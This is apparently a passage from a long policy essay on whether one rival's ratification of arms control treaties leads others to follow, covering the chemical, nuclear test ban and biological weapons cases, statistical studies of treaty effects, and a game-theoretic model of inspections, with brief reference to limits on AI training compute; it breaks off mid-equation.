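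Regional rivalry may also have influenced ratification. India and Pakistan had jointly declared in 1992 that they had no chemical weapons. After joining the convention, India revealed in June 1997 that it did have a stockpile. Pakistan still ratified four months later, even though India had misled it, perhaps because the treaty that exposed the weapons also required India to destroy them under inspection.

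The other states on the Senate's list joined slowly or not at all. Libya became a member in 2004, after secret talks with the United States and Britain about all its unconventional weapons, and Iraq in 2009, six years after the American invasion. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American military action. North Korea has never joined, so the United States still could not have ratified if it had been bound by the condition. But the opponents' worries about compliance proved reasonable. International investigators found that Syrian forces used chemical weapons again after Syria became a member, and in 2018 Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent from a secret Soviet programme to poison a former spy in England. American ratification may have made it easier for rivals to join, but it did not ensure their compliance.

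### The nuclear test ban, 1999

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. In October 1999 the US Senate rejected it, with 51 votes against, one senator voting present and 48 in favour, short of the 67 it needed. Unlike the 1997 case, this one concerns what rivals do when a leading state refuses. The United States refused only the legal commitment, and continued to refrain from testing, as it had since 1992.

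A week before the vote, Cirincione (1999) predicted in *Watershed Vote*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that Russia and China would stay out, India would refuse because China did, and Pakistan would refuse because India did. He also thought it highly probable that at least one of the four would test within two years, even if the United States did not. China would want to finish the test programme it had cut short in 1996, India's scientists and armed forces were already pressing for more tests, and some Russian officials wanted small nuclear weapons for battlefield use.

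| What Cirincione expected | What happened by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia would not ratify | Russia ratified on 30 June 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023 |
| China would not ratify | China has signed but not ratified |
| India and Pakistan would not sign | Neither has signed |
| One or more of the four would probably test within two years | None has announced a test; only North Korea has, six times between 2006 and 2017 |

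He was proved wrong about Russia within nine months, and as far as anyone has been able to establish, he was also wrong about testing. In February 2026, NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* quoted the nuclear weapons expert Ankit Panda, who said the world was in its longest period without a nuclear test since 1945. The possible exception is very small explosions, which the United States accuses both Russia and China of carrying out in secret. But some American suspicions about China predate the Senate's vote. A congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox had already written in 1999 that Chinese tests might be continuing. If they were, the Senate's refusal could not have started them.

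Russia's ratification counts against the idea that a state will stay out of a treaty simply because its rival does, but Russia risked little. The test ban could not enter into force until all 44 listed states, including the United States, ratified it, so Russia took on few duties beyond those it already had as a signatory. It also stood to gain diplomatically. Vladimir Putin had just won his first presidential election, and Russia was opposing American plans for missile defences. The Duma approved the test ban on 21 April 2000, three days before the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened a review conference in New York, where Russia could present itself as a state that kept its disarmament promises while the United States did not.

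None of these states resumed testing, perhaps partly because the United States held back too. Cirincione assumed that the treaty was the only international restraint on them, but a first test would have brought condemnation and might have led the Americans to resume, with the experience of 1,030 earlier tests. India had just faced sanctions for its 1998 tests. The states might also have had no urgent technical need to test, in which case neither the treaty nor American behaviour mattered much.

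Critics of the treaty use the testing record to argue that American restraint does not influence others. The foreword to *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Bailey and Scheber, 2011) points out that China, France, India, Pakistan, North Korea and apparently Russia tested after the United States stopped in 1992. It argues that Russia needs nuclear weapons to make up for weaker conventional forces, and that many people in Moscow and Beijing see the spread of nuclear weapons as a useful burden on the United States. American ratification could not change either interest. Iran and North Korea would also have to ratify before the treaty could enter into force, and North Korea might demand payment for doing so.

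This is good evidence that a unilateral halt does not quickly bring in everyone else. In an earlier case, the Soviet Union stopped testing on its own in August 1985, but the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. However, the list combines tests from before and after the treaty. China and France tested for the last time in 1996 and then signed it, while India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. No signatory has admitted to a test since signing. States have also sometimes stopped soon after a rival did. Moscow declared a halt in 1991, and the next year Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium on American tests, which President Clinton later extended.

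### China's wait, and India's and Pakistan's

China is the strongest example for the view that American refusal has kept other states out of the CTBT. Weitz (2012) writes in *CTBT Holdouts* that before signing in 1996, China dropped its demands that the treaty allow peaceful nuclear explosions, that the other nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and that the text leave out on-site inspections and states' own means of monitoring. The government then sent the treaty to the National People's Congress, which normally approves whatever it receives on national security. After the US Senate rejected the treaty, China's chief arms control official, Sha Zukang, said Beijing was gravely disappointed. In 2009 the foreign ministry said it would continue to promote ratification, and two years later President Hu Jintao and President Obama jointly called for the treaty's early entry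 into force.

The Congress has nevertheless never ratified it, and Weitz found no official explanation. He suggested that Beijing might be waiting for Washington to ratify before formally giving up its own option to test. Some Chinese analysts wanted their country to go first, to deprive the treaty's American opponents of an argument. Others said that China might need more tests to develop warheads that could get past American missile defences. A government that held this second view would welcome an American refusal as an excuse for its own. It would behave in public like a government sincerely waiting for a partner, so 27 years of Chinese delay do not show what China would do if the Senate approved the treaty.

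Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, an American research institute, wrote in South Asian Voices that China would follow the United States, India would follow China, and Pakistan would follow India. The Arms Control Association, an American group that supports the treaty, likewise says American ratification would spur all three to ratify. Pakistan has repeatedly said it would follow India.

India's own objections are a problem for this chain. During the negotiations, India complained that the treaty set no timetable for the nuclear powers to disarm, and that including it among the 44 states whose ratification is required was a way to coerce it. American ratification would resolve neither complaint. Some Indian analysts think India would join if every other state did, to avoid being the only one blocking the treaty. Weitz doubted that Pakistan would follow even then if it believed that joining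 would fix it in an inferior position. Krepon saw that Pakistan could instead sign first and embarrass India, but he did not expect Pakistan's nuclear establishment to try.

Nobody has been able to test the chain because the United States, which comes first in it, has not ratified. Advocates can cite the fact that every later country has also stayed out, but critics can reply that the same thing would have happened if each country had its own reasons.

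### Russia's reversal and the new testing dispute

In November 2023 Russia revoked its ratification of the test-ban treaty. It said it wanted the same status as the United States, which had signed in 1996 but never ratified, and had announced in 2018 that it would not seek ratification. Russia also promised not to test unless the United States did. It remained a signatory and stayed in the monitoring network. Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, told Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that the last of Russia's 32 monitoring stations and laboratories had been certified three years earlier and that Russia still sends their data to Vienna.

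The American refusal clearly gave Russia its justification, but it is less clear that it gave Russia its motive, since Russia had lived with the difference in status for 23 years. By 2023, however, Russia was at war in Ukraine and was using nuclear threats to discourage Western support for Kyiv. Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) calls Russia's decision cynical. Even on that reading, the Senate's vote did harm later by giving Russia an easy way to step back from the treaty while claiming only to match its rival.

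The United States and Russia have both since described possible tests as reciprocal. On 30 October 2025 President Trump wrote that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". Putin had just announced successful tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater drone. Those were tests of vehicles that carry warheads, not nuclear explosions. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) found the meaning of Trump's order still unclear months later. Putin answered in November that Russia would take "reciprocal measures" and, according to AFSA's *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?*, reportedly asked his security council to draft options for testing.

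On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China had hidden its activities by "decoupling", which means setting off the device inside a large underground space so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. China's foreign ministry called the claims "outright lies" and accused the United States of inventing an excuse for its own tests.

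Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, supported the charge with data from a station in Kazakhstan, which had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 kilometres away at Lop Nor, China's test site. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports his view that it was almost certainly a single explosion and was not consistent with an earthquake or mining. Floyd's organisation, which runs the station, described two very small events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500 tonnes of explosive power its network can reliably detect, so the data could not establish their cause. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, found no sign of an explosive test in public seismic data. The public evidence therefore neither confirms the American claim nor rules it out.

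The dispute is harder to settle because the treaty bans a nuclear "explosion" without defining the word. Lewis suggested that China and Russia may think it permits very small chain reactions. *The CTBT at 30* (2026), by Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, says instead that all five nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty understand the ban to cover any self-sustaining chain reaction. If Lewis is right, a government could run experiments that it considers lawful but its rival considers cheating.

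On-site inspectors might be able to resolve the accusation, but the treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force. By refusing to ratify it, the United States and the other holdouts therefore contributed to the uncertainty that Washington now gives as a reason to test. The treaty's critics doubt that the inspections would work, but the United States is seeking some of the same assurances outside the treaty. In September 2026 it set off a non-nuclear underground explosion to improve its detection of small tests. In October, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing China for visits to each other's nuclear sites.

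By November 2026 the United States had not announced a nuclear test or a date for one. Yeaw had said in February that it would return to testing, though not to huge explosions in the atmosphere. *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026) reported in August that he was still using suspected Chinese tests to justify preparations. Preparing a test would take 24 to 36 months, according to an American congressional report cited in Euronews' *بعد ثلاثة عقود.. الولايات المتحدة تستأنف اختبار الأسلحة النووية بأمر من ترامب* (2025). *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reported that Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to the international organisations in Vienna, repeated in November that Moscow would answer any American test with proportionate measures. Floyd also fears a "domino effect" if any major nuclear power tests.

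These statements suggest that restraint in testing depends more on what rivals do than on whether they have ratified. For more than two decades after the Senate's vote, the United States observed a halt that Russia and China claimed to observe too. Once American officials said the halt was no longer mutual, they began to talk about ending their own. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reports that specialists expected other states to follow an American test and use the opportunity to catch up. China, with only 45 known tests, would have the most to learn. The United States therefore benefits from a general halt and has good reason to observe one even though it has not ratified the treaty.

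### Biological weapons, 1969 to 1992

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep the option of an offensive programme, but the administration saw little military use for germs that act slowly and spread unpredictably, particularly as the country already had nuclear weapons to deter attack. Nixon presented the decision as an example to others and did not make it conditional on Soviet restraint.

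At first other states appeared to follow the United States. Britain had proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in July 1969, but the Soviet Union insisted on dealing with chemical and biological weapons together until March 1971, when it accepted a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, and the Senate gave its consent in 1974, according to the Congressional Record. Both superpowers were members when the treaty entered into force in March 1975. Judged by ratifications alone, this was a success for American leadership.

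The convention did not provide for inspectors. It allows members to keep germs and toxins for protective and other peaceful purposes, so a laboratory can legally hold the same material a weapons programme would use. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials accepted these terms partly because they thought they were giving up nothing valuable.

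Soviet leaders expanded their programme while they were joining the treaty. In 1973 and 1974 they created Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian institutes and factories, to develop weapons alongside the military's own laboratories. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and estimated that tens of thousands of people had worked on the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence the same year.

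A Soviet leader could have seen the American renunciation of biological weapons as an opportunity to cheat, because the weapons would be more valuable if the Soviet Union were the only superpower to have them. With no inspectors, the risk of discovery was low. The rival in the prisoner's dilemma responds to an unconditional promise in the same way. The timing fits, since the Soviet programme expanded soon after the United States stopped. But the Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since the 1920s, and it might have expanded its programme just as much if the American one had continued. It also isn't obvious what the Soviet Union gained from a secret monopoly, since a state can't deter anyone with a weapon it denies having, and the United States could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

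Soviet officials may have thought that the American biological weapons programme had continued in secret. Nixon's decision to end it still allowed defensive research, which outsiders find hard to tell apart from offensive work. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept about eleven grams of shellfish toxin despite the President's order. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, argued in 2000 that American agencies had made matters worse by feeding Moscow false reports of a continuing secret programme. Alibek said that he believed in such a programme until he visited American sites in December 1991 and saw that it had ended.

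If disbelief was the main cause, two states in something like a stag hunt failed to reassure each other. Soviet conduct only partly fits this explanation. A government that feared secret American weapons would have had good reason to demand inspections, yet the Soviet Union had long resisted them. It may have valued its own secrecy more than it feared American cheating, but in that case fear cannot be the whole explanation. Soviet officials who wanted the programme also had a strong reason to say that the United States was cheating, whether or not they believed it.

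**Bureaucratic interest.** In their history of the programme, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas give an important role to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Soviet genetics had fallen behind after the party suppressed it for years. Ovchinnikov and his allies told the leadership that the new molecular biology could produce better weapons, and the military money that followed also paid for laboratories. Unlike the other explanations, this one accounts for why the expansion relied on new genetic methods and took the form of a civilian network. It explains less well why leaders who had just agreed to a ban approved the plan. They would have needed some reason to want the weapons, or at least little fear of getting caught.

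The most plausible account combines the three explanations. Scientists and officers wanted a programme, suspicion of the Americans helped them argue for it, and the lack of inspection made it easy to approve. Inspections would have addressed the last two factors by making Soviet cheating riskier and American restraint easier to believe, but the scientists and officers would still have wanted the money. The evidence shows that Nixon's example and a treaty ratified by both states were not enough to prevent the Soviet build-up, but it does not support the stronger claim that his decision caused it.

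### What three cases can establish

The Soviet biological programme shows that a rival will not always hold back when the leading state does so first, even after the rival has joined a treaty. Russia ratified the test ban in 2000 after its rival had rejected it, so a rejection by one state does not always lead the other to refuse. We cannot infer from these two cases how often either outcome occurs. They are famous partly because the outcomes were surprising, while treaties that rivals joined and kept without much argument attract less attention.

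The cases are also poor tests of ratification. In 1997 the United States ratified a ban on chemical weapons, which it was already destroying. In 1999 it rejected a ban on nuclear tests, which it had already stopped. Nixon ended the biological weapons programme before there was a treaty to ratify. The best evidence about the effect of going first would come from a state that accepted a treaty, gave up something it would otherwise have continued, and then waited for a rival that had not yet decided, but none of these cases fits that description.

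The United States gave up little in all three cases. The armed forces no longer planned to use chemical weapons, officials thought germs had little military value, and a halt to nuclear tests preserved an American lead in knowledge. The theory of costly signals therefore suggests that rivals would learn little from such decisions. A state that gave up a weapon it considered essential might be more convincing, but its rival would also gain more by carrying on alone. The United States moved first or refused each time, so we cannot tell from these cases whether Washington would have followed a comparable first step by Moscow or Beijing.

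## Do statistical studies show that treaties change what states do?

Political scientists have also compared many states' decisions about treaties to test two claims. One is that joining a treaty changes what a state does, and the other is that when one state joins, others become more likely to join. Either could be true without the other. States might keep their promises but ignore their rivals' ratifications, or they might join because others did and then not comply.

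### States that would have complied anyway

Suppose 100 states can join a ban on a weapon that 20 of them want. Five of those 20 join, perhaps for appearances, and so do 78 of the other 80. Suppose also that the treaty has no effect, so every state that wants the weapon tries to build it. Then 5 of the 83 members, or 6 percent, have a weapons programme, compared with 15 of the 17 non-members, or 88 percent. The treaty looks effective although it hasn't stopped any state. Researchers call this the selection problem.

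In 2005 political scientists debated whether treaties change what states do, using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement as a test case. Governments that accept Article VIII may not restrict their current accounts, which include payments to foreigners for imports. In 2000 Beth Simmons had estimated that accepting it made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* that much of this difference came from selection, meaning that the countries that signed were already more likely to comply. She used two linked equations, one for signing and one for imposing restrictions, and allowed the unmeasured causes of signing and complying to overlap. This reduced the treaty's estimated effect to 13 points.

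In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) agreed that countries do not sign at random but denied that selection explained the lower figure. Von Stein had changed several parts of the original model at once, including how it accounted for the time since a country's last restrictions. Simmons and Hopkins changed one part at a time and compared the results. The first three rows of the table are for a country one year past its last restrictions, and the fourth is for the year after signing.

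| Method | Fall in the chance of restrictions (percentage points) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons's model | 26 | 20 to 32 |
| Simmons's model with von Stein's treatment of time | 12.4 | 8 to 17 |
| Von Stein's selection model | 12.9 | −4 to 29 |
| Matching | 24.2 | 3.9 to 43.1 |

The second row has no correction for selection, yet its estimate is almost the same as von Stein's. Most of the drop therefore came from the treatment of time, a technical choice on which reasonable researchers differ.

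For the last row, Simmons and Hopkins paired countries that signed with similar countries that didn't. They began with 66 signatories and 1,634 possible comparisons, each covering one country over six years. The two countries in a pair had imposed restrictions equally often in the four years before the signing and had a similar estimated chance of signing. They also looked for signs that a government was willing to open its economy, such as free movement of capital and membership of the world trade system. They found good matches for only 42 to 47 of the signatories, so the result leaves out about a third of them. Matching also can't correct for unmeasured differences.

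They also argue that a treaty can both screen out states that don't intend to comply and constrain those that join. A government that expects to comply is more likely to sign, but it may be tempted to break the rule later, when conditions change. By then it has staked its reputation on compliance, so it will try harder to comply than a similar government that never signed.

The difference between constraining and screening matters to a diplomat who wants to persuade a reluctant government to join, because only a constraining treaty would change that government's conduct. A rival deciding whether to trust a member can also learn from a treaty that only screens. In the invented example, the treaty constrained nobody, but other states could still learn a lot about a state's intentions from its membership.

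Even so, Article VIII is an easier case than a weapons treaty. Traders and investors notice quickly when a government restricts payments. A government can hide a weapons laboratory for years, so it has less reason to fear that breaking a weapons treaty will damage its reputation.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu studied the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), using data from 1970 to 2000. They treated each country in each year as a separate observation and estimated how likely it was to ratify the treaty. They then compared observations that were similar in their model, except that one country had joined and the other hadn't.

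*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the estimated chance of a state pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members of the treaty and 1.14 percent for members, about a sixth as high. Members were also less likely to acquire the weapons. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

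The essay calls this the most credible statistical estimate so far but argues that no such study is likely to settle the matter. Ideally, a researcher would assign treaty membership at random and see which states later built weapons. But some governments joined because they never wanted nuclear weapons, some wanted them but gave in to pressure, and some joined under leaders whose successors regretted it. All of them have a reason to claim that they never wanted the weapons. The econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call a question fundamentally unidentified if researchers cannot separate the supposed cause from everything that comes with it, and the treaty's effect may be such a question. Also, few states have built nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when some programmes began and ended, so recoding a handful of cases can change a result.

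Fuhrmann and Lupu reply that a hidden factor would have to be very strong to reverse their finding. Suppose the treaty does nothing, and that each year 20 percent of the governments that secretly want the bomb pursue it, while no others do. For selection to explain the whole gap between the estimated rates, a third of non-members but only about 6 percent of members would have to secretly want the bomb, even though the two groups look alike in everything the researchers measured. Such a large difference is possible, because a government that refuses to join may be keeping its options open for reasons that do not appear in the data.

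Diplomatic records can help show what governments wanted. O'Mahoney (2020), in *The smiling Buddha effect*, used them to study why Italy, Japan and South Korea ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty soon after India's nuclear test of May 1974. He found that the United States and Canada pressed them to ratify by using access to nuclear fuel and technology as leverage. Canada explicitly made the supply of reactors to South Korea and uranium to Italy conditional on ratification. Before the test, Henry Kissinger had secretly told Japan that Washington did not want it to ratify, so that China would remain unsure of Japan's plans.

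These cases count against the idea that every member joined because ratification suited it anyway. They also make the statistics harder to interpret, because a supplier's threat could have discouraged a weapons programme by itself. The gap between members and non-members may therefore reflect both the treaty's effect and the effect of pressure to join it. O'Mahoney adds that governments' views on nuclear weapons change over time, as Washington's did after the Indian test, and that studies that treat these views as fixed may identify the wrong cause.

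Sceptics such as Richard Betts argue that the treaty is an effect, not a cause, of states' decisions not to build nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* answers that outsiders have used information from inspections to put pressure on suspected cheats, and that the fear of discovery probably deterred others. This deterrent effect is hard to prove because nobody can count the programmes that governments never started. But the sceptics would have to explain why a greater risk of discovery made no difference.

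Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with the inspections and outside pressure that came with it, probably made many states less likely to seek nuclear weapons, though nobody can say with much confidence how much less likely. This finding concerns the states that the treaty forbids to have nuclear weapons. The treaty let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep theirs, so the finding does not show how nuclear-armed states behave when they have to give something up.

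### Does one state's ratification lead others to ratify?

The best-known statistical evidence on this second claim comes from environmental treaties. In *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics*, Campbell, Marrs and colleagues (2019) recorded when each state ratified treaties that opened for ratification worldwide between 1972 and 2000. The study covered 198 agreements, according to *The power of one country to influence treaty ratification* (2019), a summary from Ohio State University's Mershon Center. The researchers inferred influence from the order in which states ratified. For example, if France repeatedly ratified treaties within a few years after Britain did, their model could estimate that Britain had a positive influence on France.

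Marrs, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring Influence Networks from Longitudinal Bipartite Relational Data*, had set out the method. In its simplest form, the model predicts whether state i joins treaty j in year t by adding up two kinds of influence:

y(i, j, t) = Σ a(s, i) × [state s's recent record on treaty j] + Σ b(l, j) × [state i's recent record on treaty l] + error

The first sum runs over all states. The number a(s, i) measures how much more likely state i is to join a treaty after state s joins, and it is negative if i becomes less likely to join. The second sum runs over all treaties and accounts for the chance that joining one leads a state to join another. In the environmental study, "recent" means the previous three years. The researchers also accounted for national wealth, democracy and other characteristics.

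They then used the model to estimate what would have happened if the United States had not ratified the United Nations climate convention in 1992. In the model, Russia's chance of ratifying by 2000 was about 40 percent without American ratification and about 85 percent with it, the largest change for any country. Skyler Cranmer, one of the researchers, concluded, "Superpowers can influence each other even if they're rivals."

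This claim is stronger than the evidence for it. Campbell and colleagues found no significant direct influence of the United States on Russia. Their estimate for Russia comes from indirect paths, in which American ratification makes other states more likely to ratify, and those states' decisions then affect Russia's. They describe their results as correlations that are consistent with influence.

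The order of events can also mislead, because two states may act one after the other for the same reason. The climate convention took effect in March 1994, and Russia ratified it that December, three months before the members' first conference. Russia may have been responding to this timetable, and several states may have responded to the chemical weapons ban's timetable in the same way. A researcher using a model of this kind could likewise have concluded that South Korea and Italy influenced Japan to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, when the same suppliers were pressing all three.

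Some of the estimated influences may be coincidences. The model covers 186 states, which makes more than 34,000 possible influences of one state on another, and the researchers used a statistical penalty that sets weak ones to zero. One of the strongest that remained was Cape Verde's influence on Botswana. Campbell and colleagues suggest that Cape Verde, a small island state exposed to climate change, acts as an opinion leader. This is possible, but it would be more convincing with evidence that officials in Botswana paid attention to Cape Verde.

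Marrs and colleagues' model scored 0.70, and an older model 0.10, on a measure of how well a model picks out the few ratifications among many possible ones, where 1 is perfect. The researchers calculated both scores on the same data they had used to fit the models. For later years that the models had not seen, they claim only that theirs did at least as well as the older one. They also explain that their model's estimates are averages for the whole period, which combine the Cold War with the friendlier decade that followed.

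Even if these influences are real, they may not apply to weapons treaties. When a state cuts its pollution, its neighbours get cleaner air whether or not they join the treaty, so they may be tempted to leave the cuts to others. The study found some signs of this, since states were less likely to ratify after others on their continent had done so, but such negative influences were uncommon. A rival that stays outside a weapons treaty can gain much more, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The climate convention also set no binding limits on emissions, so Russia gave up little by following the United States. Campbell and colleagues expect influence to work somewhat differently in other areas, such as trade and human rights.

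In arms control, Kristian Gleditsch and three co-authors found that states' commitment to the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines rose with the number of signatories, according to Tobias Risse's survey of the literature. This suggests that states respond to one another's decisions about weapons. However, the United States, Russia and China did not join the ban, though most other states did, so a treaty can gain wide membership without including the leading military powers.

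### Rivalry and support for arms control

In his own research, Risse examined whether states with dangerous rivals oppose arms control. He measured states' support by their votes on 1,178 resolutions that the United Nations General Assembly adopted after the Cold War, classifying each resolution by whether it strengthened or weakened arms control. He preferred votes to ratifications because ratification data cover only treaties that negotiators concluded, and because foreign pressure or a hostile legislature can decide whether a state ratifies.

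*External threats and state support for arms control* (Risse, 2024) found that disputes and rivalries had no significant overall effect on states' support for arms control. Threats may have nothing to do with that support, or they may have opposing effects that offset each other. A threatened state has more reason to oppose limits because it wants weapons for itself, but also more reason to support them because they would restrict its enemy's weapons.

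In *Interstate rivalry, major power status, and state support for arms control*, Risse (2025) separated the major powers from other states. Lesser powers supported arms control less if they had a major power as a rival, but such a rivalry made no significant difference among major powers. Risse argues that a major power can shape a treaty so that it restricts a weaker rival more than itself, whereas two major powers can each block terms that favour the other. In his dissertation, Risse gives Iran and North Korea as examples of states that rejected the Arms Trade Treaty because they thought it favoured powerful exporters such as the United States.

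This research challenges the common belief that states reject arms control whenever they need it most. Russia and China have both supported measures that would restrain American weapons. But the research found no evidence of an effect for major powers, and it could easily have missed a real one because scholars usually count only seven major powers since the Cold War: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. A vote in the General Assembly also does not bind a government, so it can vote for limits that it would never accept in a binding treaty. Risse did not test whether one major power's commitment changes another's vote.

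Support for limits may also depend on who proposes them. Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on democracy and state support for arms control* describes another study, in which Risse finds that democracies are more favourable to nuclear arms control when other democracies initiate it, and less favourable when non-democracies do. If the same were true of AI, the United States might be less receptive to a Chinese proposal than to an identical British one.

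### From many states to two rivals

None of these studies measures what happens when one of two leading rivals accepts a burdensome limit before the other. The climate study's 85 percent is a poor estimate of the chance that China would follow the United States into a limit on training compute. That figure describes Russia in the 1990s and a treaty that required little of it, and the model derived it mostly from the influence of other countries' decisions. China would have to give up something that its leaders may consider essential to their security, and the decisions of dozens of smaller states would matter less to them than what the United States was doing.

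The estimate for the Non-Proliferation Treaty is hard to apply to the United States and China because it may include the effect of pressure from stronger states, which neither would face. It does give some reason to believe that a state that ratifies and accepts inspection is more likely to comply than a similar state that does neither. This would help a rival decide whether to trust a government that had already joined, but it would not show whether the rival would join too.

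Researchers also disagree about why states join treaties. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, groups the explanations into national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits tied to the treaty and domestic politics. He concludes that existing research is not yet enough to decide between them and that several causes often work together. A rival's ratification could strongly influence a government that feels threatened or isolated but hardly affect one whose main obstacle is its own legislature. An average across many states would therefore not show how Washington or Beijing would respond to a rival that ratified first.

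## Why do rivals refuse the inspections that would reassure them?

Inspections can give a doubtful rival enough confidence to hold back, and they cost far less than an arms race. Yet states often refuse them, and seldom agree to limit their weapons at all. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

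Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse inspections because of the transparency-security trade-off: access good enough to prove compliance may also help a rival attack the state or outdo it in an arms race. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles, for example, may also learn how to hit the base. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete because a state that wants to prove it isn't arming can let the other side look.

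### A deal without inspections

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states that bargain repeatedly over a dispute. One of them, the arming state, can try to build a new weapon that would let it demand better terms. The other, the monitoring state, watches and can respond. Each period has four steps:

1. The monitoring state offers a settlement or starts a conflict, which can mean a war, sanctions or a military build-up of its own.
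2. The arming state decides whether to admit monitors, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
3. If it accepts, it decides whether to spend money on the weapon in secret.
4. The effort may succeed, in which case everyone learns of it. If it fails, the monitoring state may still find evidence of it before the next period.

Monitoring can miss cheating but never produces false evidence of it. Without a deal, the arming state keeps monitors out and tries to build the weapon, and the monitoring state either tolerates this or starts a conflict. A deal spares both states these losses, because the arming state refrains from building the weapon and the monitoring state rewards it with a better settlement.

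Sometimes the monitoring state can rely on national technical means, which are its own tools, such as satellites and seismic sensors, or on spies. A deal without inspections is then possible if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

- δ is the discount factor, or how much the next period counts.
- λ is the chance that one period of effort produces the weapon.
- τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects a period of effort that has not yet produced it.
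- S is the surplus, or how much better off the two states are in total with a deal than without one.
- k is the cost to the arming state of one period of effort.
- W is what the arming state can expect from then on if it gets the weapon.
- V is what it can expect if the other state catches it and the deal collapses.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from the weapon minus the cost of trying to get it. The left-hand side is the reward the arming state expects to lose by cheating. It includes λ as well as τ because the weapon itself also reveals the cheating.

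Suppose, purely for illustration, that δ is 0.9, λ and k are both 0.1, and the disputed issues are worth 10 in total. Without a deal, an arms race leaves the monitoring state with 6 and the arming state with 3, and wastes the remaining 1. The surplus S is therefore 1, and V is 3. If the arming state gets the weapon, it can expect 9, so W − V is 6.

1. The temptation to cheat is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 6, or 0.44.
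2. The expected loss from cheating is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 1, or 0.09 + 0.81τ.
3. A deal requires 0.09 + 0.81τ ≥ 0.44, so τ must be at least 0.35 ÷ 0.81, or about 0.43.

The monitoring state must therefore have at least a 43 percent chance of detecting cheating in each period. If the weapon were less valuable, so that W − V was 4, about 21 percent would be enough. This is why Coe and Vaynman think that limiting a technically advanced state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than limiting it to none, since a few secret weapons matter less to a state that already has a hundred.

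### How inspections can break the deal

Suppose the monitoring state's own sensors detect cheating only 20 percent of the time, and inspectors would raise this to 60 percent. If the inspectors learned nothing else of military value, the two states could make a deal. Coe and Vaynman show that some level of imperfect inspection always supports a deal in such a case, however strong the temptation to cheat.

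This result depends on the assumption that periods are short, so that one period of effort rarely produces the weapon. In the example, doubling λ to 0.2 raises the temptation to 0.98, while the expected loss cannot exceed 0.9 even if detection is certain. The states then cannot make a deal, because agreeing to wait gives the arming state a chance to finish the weapon before the other responds. Good inspections can support a deal only if the monitoring state has time to act on what it learns.

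In practice inspectors do learn other things. Let X be what the monitoring state could get from a conflict that it starts after its inspectors have been inside. A deal with inspections must meet two conditions. One is the condition above, with a higher τ and with S and V recalculated for a conflict in which the arming state's secrets are exposed. The other is:

1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

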